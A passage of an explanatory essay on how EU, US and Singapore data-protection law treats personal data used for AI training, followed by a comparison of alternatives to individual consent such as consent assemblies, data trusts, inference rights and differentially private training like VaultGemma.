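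In April 2026, EU governments opposed a new article on legitimate interests and AI. The existing legitimate interests ground stayed in the GDPR, and developers could go on using it. Agence Europe reported the governments' opposition under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, which could suggest otherwise.

Valid consent under the GDPR is hard to obtain. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so a chatbot setting that allows training by default can't produce valid consent. The company must be able to prove that each person agreed, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Article 9 bans processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit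 consent, and another is for data that people have clearly made public themselves.

The GDPR is less strict about comprehension than the Belmont Report. A company must explain itself in plain language, but it doesn't have to test whether anyone has understood. Someone who clicks "I agree" after a few seconds can probably still give valid consent if the information was there and the click was deliberate.

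Developers have practical reasons to prefer a legal ground other than consent. Consent requires a clear action, which a scraper can't get from people it never contacts. A chatbot company can ask its users, but consent has to be specific, and a general-purpose model has no settled purpose. People who withdraw consent can also demand that the company erase their data, which is difficult after training. The contract ground doesn't help much either, because it covers only the processing needed to provide the service, and the chatbot company can write the warehouse employee's email without training a later model on her request.

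Legitimate interests suits developers better because it permits an opt-out. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that practitioners had a "reasonably robust assumption" that they could rely on it for training. They could cite a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

### The three-step test

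The Board wrote that opinion, Opinion 28/2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe. The opinion explains how regulators should apply the legitimate-interests test to AI models.

The company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so most developers should pass this step easily.

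Next, the processing must be necessary. If the company could build nearly the same model without personal data, or with much less of it, it should do so.

Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the data subjects. The Board's considerations include how sensitive the data are, what could happen to people as a result, and what they could reasonably expect. Their expectations depend partly on where the data came from, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether they know the data are online. The Board says mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make people expect it. That seems right, given how few people read such policies.

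A company can strengthen its case in the balancing test by reducing the effect on people. The Board's suggestions include removing names, leaving out certain websites, respecting robots.txt, letting people object without giving a reason, and leaving a reasonable time between announcing the training and starting it.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test on 23 May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and a German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked for an urgent injunction. The court refused. It accepted Meta's interest in developing its AI, saw no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective, and decided the balance favoured Meta. Meta would use only posts that anyone could already see, and said it would remove details such as full names and phone numbers. It had also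 told users in advance, and they could object or make their posts private.

The court reached this result even though people who had posted years earlier could hardly have expected their posts to be used for AI training. It also recognised that posts contain data about third parties, who may have no account and no convenient way to object. It reasoned that the ban in Article 9 applies to sensitive data about these people only once they ask for its removal, much as the EU's Court of Justice had treated search engines. If a colleague writes publicly on Facebook about the employee's illness, the employee therefore has to find out about the post before she can ask Meta to leave it out.

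The court made only a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, and its ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The ruling is still a useful example because the judges applied the whole test to a real training plan and didn't find that Meta needed consent.

### Whose interests the test counts

As worded, the test counts a wider range of people's interests in favour of training than against it. A company may rely on its own legitimate interests or those of a third party, such as the people who will use a better chatbot. It must weigh these against the interests and rights of "the data subject". When a company trains a tattoo-recognition tool on Adam's photographs, Adam is the data subject. The interests of the police who will use the tool can count in favour of training. If they later detain Ben because of the tool, his interests don't count against training on a literal reading, because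 he isn't in the data.

The Board's opinion is somewhat broader. The Board says mass scraping could make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. It also mentions models that discriminate or screen job applications. Such harms affect many people at once, including some who supplied no data. But the Board discusses them as risks to data subjects and doesn't explain how a developer should take into account people whose data it doesn't hold.

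The same gap affects the Board's test for whether a model is anonymous, which matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The chance of getting personal data out of the model must be insignificant, but this requirement covers only data about people in the training set. A model could pass the test and still be very good at guessing from an attendance record who is ill.

The Cologne court came close to the question of inference when it considered what Meta's finished AI might do, such as spread disinformation or manipulate people. It thought these harms were too hard to foresee for it to weigh them against the training, and said that people could take action over them separately. This is reasonable for a general-purpose model, since no judge could list all its uses, but it postpones the question of inference until someone uses the model.

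The GDPR does apply at that later stage. When the manager pastes the employee's email into an AI tool, her employer is processing her data and needs its own legal ground. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, the Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. By the same reasoning, a tool that deduces a pregnancy or an illness from the employee's absences is processing health data, and her employer would rarely have an exception that allowed it.

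The law therefore gives her more protection against her manager than against the training that made the inference possible, but she can use that protection only if she finds out about the inference. The GDPR protects her as an identifiable person, so it helps her much less against the insurer, which could use group statistics alone to raise the price of cover for all warehouse staff on rotating shifts.

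The GDPR's impact assessments could address group harm more directly. An organisation must carry one out before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to "natural persons", a term that covers more people than "data subjects". Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives. A developer could use the assessment to consider people like Ben, but it doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it did.

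### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR, naming legitimate interests as a possible ground for processing personal data "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" (quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that necessity and the balancing test would still apply. Companies would also have to offer safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

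The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the package. In April 2026 the Council opposed the new article. A compromise text of 21 May still left it out, but *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that the text had new language suggesting that AI developers might rely on legitimate interest. Much of the reform had moved into recitals, explanatory passages that influence how courts read a law but aren't binding, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By September the article was back as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes it.

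Under the agreed text, as Cornelißen (2026) summarises it in *Daten-Omnibus*, organisations that develop or operate an AI system or model may process personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, without consent. The balancing test remains because it is part of the legitimate interests ground. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council describes the changes as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data".

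The rule for sensitive data is narrower. A training set may include such data only if the company didn't collect them on purpose. If the company finds any, it must delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, stop them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft from May that would also have excluded sensitive data that came from people's prompts, which is how the chatbot company learned about the employee's clinic. Cornelißen describes no such exclusion in the October text. The rule covers sensitive facts that a model stores and repeats, not ones that it infers.

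The privacy group noyb criticizes Article 88bis in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026). It argues that the article would generally put AI companies' profits before people's rights, even for people who have never been customers and for data they typed decades ago. noyb also says the article's references to Article 21 and to general compliance duties add nothing, since those already apply.

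The Council's case is mainly economic. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council presidency, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues more specifically that naming the ground would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could create new uncertainty.

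noyb goes too far in saying that processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, because the balancing test would still apply. Its complaint about the safeguards is stronger. Under Article 21, people who object to processing based on legitimate interests must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing. The Commission's draft would have made it unconditional for AI, so the Council's version seems to give people less control. The employee might have to explain her illness to the chatbot company in order to keep it out of the training data.

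The article would also cover operating an AI system, so an employer that uses an AI tool to screen attendance records could try to rely on the article. The restrictions on health data might still prevent this.

A legal commentary, *Digital Omnibus*, predicts that the Commission's version will make little practical difference, since companies could already cite an interest in AI and would still have to assess each case. It adds that it is often hard to foresee what an AI system will derive from data. This is a problem for the balancing test, because a company can't properly weigh consequences it can't anticipate.

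Germany very probably voted against the Council's position, though reports conflict. noyb says that the Council approved the change with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted no. Rudl's account is more specific about the vote, which was on the whole package. Germany's reasons, according to Rudl, included the lack of an impact assessment, and it had also resisted a limit on how soon websites can repeat a cookie request.

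Germany wasn't trying to protect people from AI training. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Germany had pressed harder than any other country for looser rules, and had wanted to exempt some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR entirely. In September, *KI: EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“* (noyb, 2026) reported that Germany also wanted to cut back people's rights to information and correction from AI companies. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) counts Germany among the supporters of the technology companies' lobbying campaign. noyb is therefore probably right about Germany's view of the AI provision, but wrong if it means the final vote.

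Some governments objected to the AI provision. According to Ströbele Romero, Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI would conflict with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Of the two members leading the work, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says there can be no compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says their committees' joint draft from June largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated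 decisions.

In November, Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the GDPR's right of access, which lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. An access request is one of the few ways the warehouse employee could discover what her manager's tool had inferred. Cornelißen notes that the Council's position would make it easier for organisations to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive.

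### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Some kinds of data, such as medical records, have their own rules, and the Common Rule covers federally supported research. But no federal law requires a company to get consent before it trains on ordinary personal data. The main limit is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that promises not to train on chats and then does so probably breaks this law, but the legal risk is much lower for a company that never made the promise.

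A company can't always escape a privacy promise by changing its policy. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers. It later changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected, which the FTC treated as unfair. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on existing data could also be unfair or deceptive. A change that a company announces openly and applies only to future data is harder to challenge on this ground, even if the new terms are as broad as those Meta published for businesses in October 2026.

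CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation has not yet shown whether either company broke the law.

The ban on unfair practices could in principle cover inference better than the European balancing test does. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The injured consumers needn't be the company's own customers, and the employee can't avoid an inference that rests on what strangers disclosed. But the injury would be hard to prove, because the FTC doesn't usually act on speculative harm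 and nobody knows how often people lose jobs or money because of such inferences.

The FTC has already treated selling some inferences as unfair. In December 2024, it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of unfairly selling sensitive facts about people, such as their medical decisions and religious views, that the companies had inferred from the movements of people's phones. But each inference came from the person's own location record, so the case doesn't settle whether learning about one person from other people's data can be unfair.

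Some states require companies to disclose what they train on. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to say in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. The employee could learn from these disclosures that a company trains on personal data, but not whether her own data were included. Neither law requires a company to describe what its model can infer about people who aren't in the data.

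California's general privacy law goes further by counting inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences. The law covers the employee's profile, but not the general rule about Monday absences that a company might use to create it.

### Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires consent unless an exception applies, and the exceptions are broad. An organisation does not need consent for publicly available data, so the Act permits much of the scraping that a developer in Europe would have to justify under the balancing test.

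Another exception lets a company use data it already holds to improve its products or develop new ones. It applies only if the company could not reasonably do this without identifiable data and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission explains in its March 2024 guidelines how this exception can apply to developing AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. A chatbot company might argue that the exception also covers using the employee's request to train its model.

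The Act also has an exception for legitimate interests. As in Europe, the organisation must assess the likely harm and show that its interests outweigh that harm, but the assessment considers the adverse effect on "the individual" whose data the organisation uses.

The exception for research comes closest to dealing with inference. An organisation may use personal data for research without consent if there is a clear public benefit and if, among other conditions, it won't use the results to make a decision that affects the individual. The last condition limits what someone may do with a finding, which a consent form for AI training rarely does. But it protects only the people whose data went into the research. In the worked example, the company could promise never to use its results against any of the 2,000 workers it studied and still sell the tool to the employee's manager.

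## What could supplement or replace individual consent?

Singapore's research exception limits what an organisation may do with a finding, regardless of what the people in the data agreed to. Some proposals would place similar limits on AI companies and extend them to protect people who are not in the data. Others would keep consent but change how often companies ask for it, or who gives it.

### Asking repeatedly, or asking once

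Dynamic consent replaces the single form with a website where people can see how researchers are using their data and change their choices at any time. Someone might allow all low-risk studies in advance but decide separately on riskier ones. Jane Kaye's team at the University of Oxford coined the term, and several medical studies have adopted the method.

A chatbot company could build something similar. The warehouse employee could see which training runs had used her chats, remove the ones about her health before the next run, and allow some purposes but not others. If the company also deleted the chats she removed, it would have less of her own data from which to infer a pregnancy.

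Letting people choose the purposes their data is used for would be harder, because a model that can word a sick-leave email can also guess what the email leaves out. A company could respect those choices only by training separate models. Dynamic consent also can't reach most of the people in web-scraped data.

The CHRIS study, a long-running health project in South Tyrol, was the first to use dynamic consent in a biobank, a store of samples and data for future research. After ten years, participants valued being able to change their choices, but few had done so. In another study, 58% of respondents called renewed requests for consent a waste of time and 51% said that being asked made them feel respected and involved, so at least 9% held both views.

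Many biobanks instead use broad consent, the approach Steinsbekk and others prefer. The biobank asks people once, and an ethics committee reviews later studies. An AI company could also ask once, then submit each training run to an independent committee for review. The committee could consider people like Ben, the stranger with the gang tattoo, who would never be asked to sign a consent form.

A review committee would need a wider remit than American review boards have, so that it could consider long-range effects. It would also have less to review than a biobank committee, which sees a proposal with a research question. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list what customers will ask it. A committee could more fully review a specific product, such as a tool that screens attendance records.

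### Letting a group decide

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz et al., 2026) proposes letting a "consent assembly" decide whether personal data may be used. It would be modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers would invite thousands of people at random, then hold a lottery among those who volunteer to choose a panel that resembles the population. The panel would hear from companies and independent experts before accepting a use of data, rejecting it or setting conditions. Each assembly would consider one purpose, so companies wouldn't each need their own.

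In one of their imagined cases, a start-up wants to train an image generator and offers to pay several platforms for images their users have uploaded. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such generators existed. The assembly includes people who have never uploaded a photo, because they may appear in other people's photos. The assembly refuses the offer, partly because the old consent didn't cover a technology that users couldn't foresee.

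The researchers wrote the ending themselves, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how a real assembly would vote. They report no trial. The closest precedents they mention are assemblies that discussed what the public wants from AI, held in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI.

An assembly's main advantage over an individual form is that it can weigh the interests of people who supplied no data. Dissenters are harder to accommodate. Kyi and colleagues would let people opt out of the collective decision. If the assembly has allowed training, a dissenter can keep her own data out, but she is no better protected from inference than anyone else who refuses.

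If the assembly has refused, letting individuals opt out of that refusal can defeat its purpose. Suppose Adam, the former gang member, wants to give his tattoo photographs to a company. If he is allowed to, the assembly's refusal doesn't protect Ben, but if he isn't, strangers have overruled him about pictures of his own body. A collective refusal has to bind some people who want to share, and that needs a stronger justification than saving them the trouble of reading a form.

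Kyi and colleagues also suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. If only 60% opposed a use, the assembly would make no recommendation, and the result would depend on existing law, which often allows training.

It is also unclear whom a panel can represent. A photo platform has users in many countries, but a national regulator would probably recruit panel members from only one. The researchers suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, such as children or people whom AI systems have harmed in the past. That works for groups people already recognise, but it would leave out those they don't, such as workers who miss Mondays.

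A permanent body could remove the need to recruit a new panel for every question. In a data trust, trustees manage people's data or data rights and have a legal duty to act for those people's benefit. In 2019, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed letting people choose between trusts with different policies. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who vote on how to run it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets people decide which research projects may use their health data.

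Either kind of body could bargain with an AI company on behalf of thousands of people. It might refuse to sell their data, or agree only if the company promised not to offer tools for screening workers. Members who disagreed could leave, but they couldn't remove their data from a model already trained on it.

But trustees owe their duty to the members. Selling a warehouse's attendance records for a high price might serve the members well but also make it easier to infer why someone outside the trust misses work on Mondays. Unlike the Havasupai's tribal government, a trust that people join individually has no authority to speak for outsiders. It also has little bargaining power if its members' words are already on public web pages.

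### Duties that hold whatever people agreed to

Solove would keep individual consent but make it less powerful. In *Murky Consent*, he argues that the law treats consent as either present or absent, although most privacy consent falls somewhere in between. He would treat this "murky" consent as a limited licence that a court or regulator could easily find invalid.

A company relying on it would have four duties. It would have to ask for consent in a way that fits the risk, so a notice might be enough for a trivial use of data but not for a dangerous one. It could not use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect. It would have to put their interests before its own. And it could not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

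AI training is one of Solove's examples. At present, a company can often add a sentence about training to its privacy notice, and many people will accept it. Under his second duty, that sentence wouldn't be enough if people didn't reasonably expect their data to be used for training.

That protection may weaken as training on chats becomes familiar. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, the Oxford scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt object to a similar test in European law because a practice can become normal without being justified.

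Under the third duty, loyalty, a company that holds people's data has obligations somewhat like a trustee's. Solove and other scholars base this duty on the difference in power between the company and those people. It would probably stop the chatbot company from selling an advertiser its guess that the employee is pregnant. It would protect her less from her manager's questions, because he may also be a customer to whom the company owes loyalty. If the employee had never used the chatbot, the company might owe her no loyalty.

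Solove's fourth duty reaches further because it would make consent invalid if it could cause unwarranted harm to society. He says society has an interest in one person's choices when they affect others. A regulator could use this duty against a pregnancy score like Target's, even if every woman on the baby registry had agreed to the analysis. However, invalidating consent doesn't stop a company that can rely on another legal ground, such as legitimate interests in Europe.

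Solove acknowledges that existing laws contain only some of these duties and that enforcement is often weak. He wants regulators to decide case by case what is reasonable, and thinks companies should feel uneasy whenever they use personal data. This may make careless companies more cautious, but it could also deter a small charity that can't afford a legal opinion from using the data at all, while a large developer accepts the risk.

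### Limits on inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt would regulate the conclusions companies draw as well as the data they collect. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions.

Before making such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for their purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the result.

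Suppose a company sells employers a tool that infers illness from Monday absences. If half the people it flags are healthy, the tool may be too unreliable to use. Even if it is right 95% of the time, the company still has to explain why an employer should be guessing about illness at all, no matter whose data the tool learned from. A rule about accuracy alone would not require that explanation.

Two laws offer partial precedents. From 2010, German law required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and banned predictions based solely on someone's address, but that provision is no longer in force. Since July 2026, people in Connecticut have been able to see inferences companies have made about them and contest some profiling decisions, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut the Provisions State Adds New Provisions to Its Privacy Law*.

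A successful challenge would not always change the outcome. Someone could disprove a company's false inference that she owned a house, but if it predicted that she would default on a loan within five years, she could only offer more information and hope the company reconsidered. Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave the decision with the company. They also warn that trade secrets law could let companies withhold details of their models.

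The right fits a specialised tool better than a chatbot. A manager who pastes one email into a general-purpose model isn't making inferences on a large scale, and the developer didn't choose the question. Letting data subjects stop companies from building models would be the simplest way to prevent this, but Wachter and Mittelstadt reject it because they think it would sacrifice too many public and commercial benefits.

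Some American states now apply their rules on sensitive data to inferences. *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, a rule in the Code of Colorado Regulations, requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive inferences. A narrow exception allows processing without consent for people over 13, but only if the purpose is obvious from the context and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, shares it with nobody and uses it for no other purpose.

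Maryland has included inferred data in its definition of sensitive data since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round Up* (2026). This could have a larger effect than Colorado's rule because Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data and allows companies to process it only when strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, so consent alone isn't enough. New Jersey banned the sale of sensitive data on 30 June 2026, and Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes a trend towards bans that apply regardless of consent.

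Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, objects that a company can't notify people it has never dealt with or ask for their consent. Her example is a smart home assistant that notices a user's spouse coming home late and recommends supplements for insomnia. This is a strong objection to Colorado's rule, which relies on consent, but a weaker one to a ban on selling inferences, because a company can obey the ban without contacting anyone.

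These state laws would also generally not cover the manager's guess about the employee, because Colorado, Maryland and Connecticut protect people as consumers and exclude those acting in an employment context. Anti-discrimination laws might cover it if she could prove what he had done.

### Limits built into training

*VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google, describes a billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. When Google released the model, it was the largest of its kind with publicly available parameters.

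Private training changes the usual gradient step by capping what each piece of text contributes and adding noise. The software uses

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient from one piece of text, B is the expected number of pieces in the batch, and C is the most that any piece can contribute. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 pieces, and the noise in any one direction had a typical size of 0.61 × C.

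The employee's email could therefore move the total by at most C, which is not much more than the noise. A thousand people's messages that all pushed the model in the same direction could move the total by up to 1,000 × C, and the noise would hardly hide the pattern they shared.

VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2, so adding or removing one piece of text can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus a small amount, δ, of about one in nine billion.

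The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not people. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. If seven copies appear in seven different sequences, the limit rises from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which offers no practical protection. The protection is similarly weak for someone with dozens of web pages about her.

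These are worst-case limits, and the model did much better in a test. Google gave it the first 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even counting near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

The privacy guarantee greatly reduced performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without the guarantee. Google says VaultGemma's overall performance resembles that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

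Private training can also make models generate more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an older model on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate new versions. For articles about AI that were new to the model, an average of 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training. That fell to 33.8% after private training with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8, although the drop at 16 was not statistically significant. VaultGemma was also less factually accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

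Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. This helps protect private facts, such as the name of someone's clinic. But the models often generated false information instead, which could harm a person in a different way.

A developer could pretrain a model in the ordinary way, then use differential privacy only when training it further on user data. This would protect the employee's chats but not information about her on the web pages used in pretraining. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

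Filtering removes personal data before training starts. Google also filtered "certain personal information" from VaultGemma's training data. Filters work best on details with a recognisable format, such as card numbers, and will still miss some personal data, as the face detector missed some faces in CommonPool.

Even a filter that removed every name and number would leave in remarks like "third Monday off since the summer". A developer could try to remove every remark that might teach a model about people's health, but the model would then be much less useful to patients and nurses.

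### Reasons to keep asking individuals

Some people object to AI training on principle. A translator may not want her emails used to build a system that could replace her colleagues, even if excluding the emails makes no measurable difference. Differential privacy doesn't address her objection, because she objects to the use itself and not to what the model might reveal, and an assembly could outvote her. Only a right to refuse respects her objection, much as a vegetarian's choice deserves respect whether or not it saves an animal.

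Solove also points out that the law usually lets people make choices that others consider foolish. Without consent, officials would have to decide in advance which of countless uses of data to allow.

Individual consent also gives people bargaining power. Kyi and colleagues cite research on "data strikes", in which users withhold their data together to pressure a company. A strike is easier to organise if each user has a right to refuse. One refusal achieves little, as the worked example showed, but a company that expects thousands has a reason to offer better terms.

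Finally, consent is a check on companies that would otherwise judge for themselves whether their use of data is justified. A company relying on legitimate interests does the first balancing test itself. Under Solove's scheme, it would make the first decision about what loyalty requires, and under Wachter and Mittelstadt's, it would write the justification for its own inferences. Both proposals call for outside scrutiny, but a regulator may not act for years, if ever. Consent lets the employee refuse immediately, without having to persuade anyone that the company got the balance wrong.

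### The proposals compared

No study has tested these proposals against one another, so the table gives a judgement of what each could do about the three forms of aggregate harm if properly enforced.

| Proposal | Inference from a person's own data | Inference from other people's data | Group harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consent | Helps if the company deletes what she withdraws | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
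| Broad consent with ethics review | Helps if the committee restricts reuse | Helps if the committee may consider outsiders | Helps if the committee may consider long-range effects |
| Consent assembly | Helps if companies follow its decision | Helps if a refusal binds people who want to share | Helps mainly groups that people already recognise |
| Data trust or cooperative | Helps members negotiate limits | Little help for outsiders | Little help unless much of the group joins |
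| Murky consent and loyalty duties | Strong against disloyal uses | Depends on the duty to avoid harm to society | Depends on the duty to avoid harm to society |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Strong for specialised tools, weak for a single question to a chatbot | The same, whoever supplied the data | Partial, because individuals have to bring the challenges |
| State rules on sensitive inferences | Strong for consumers, weak for employees | Covers identifiable consumers, but consent is hard to obtain | Little effect on group statistics |
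| Training with differential privacy | Limits memorisation, but not inference from text someone gives the model | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Filtering of personal data | Removes recognisable details but leaves subtler clues | Little effect | Little effect |
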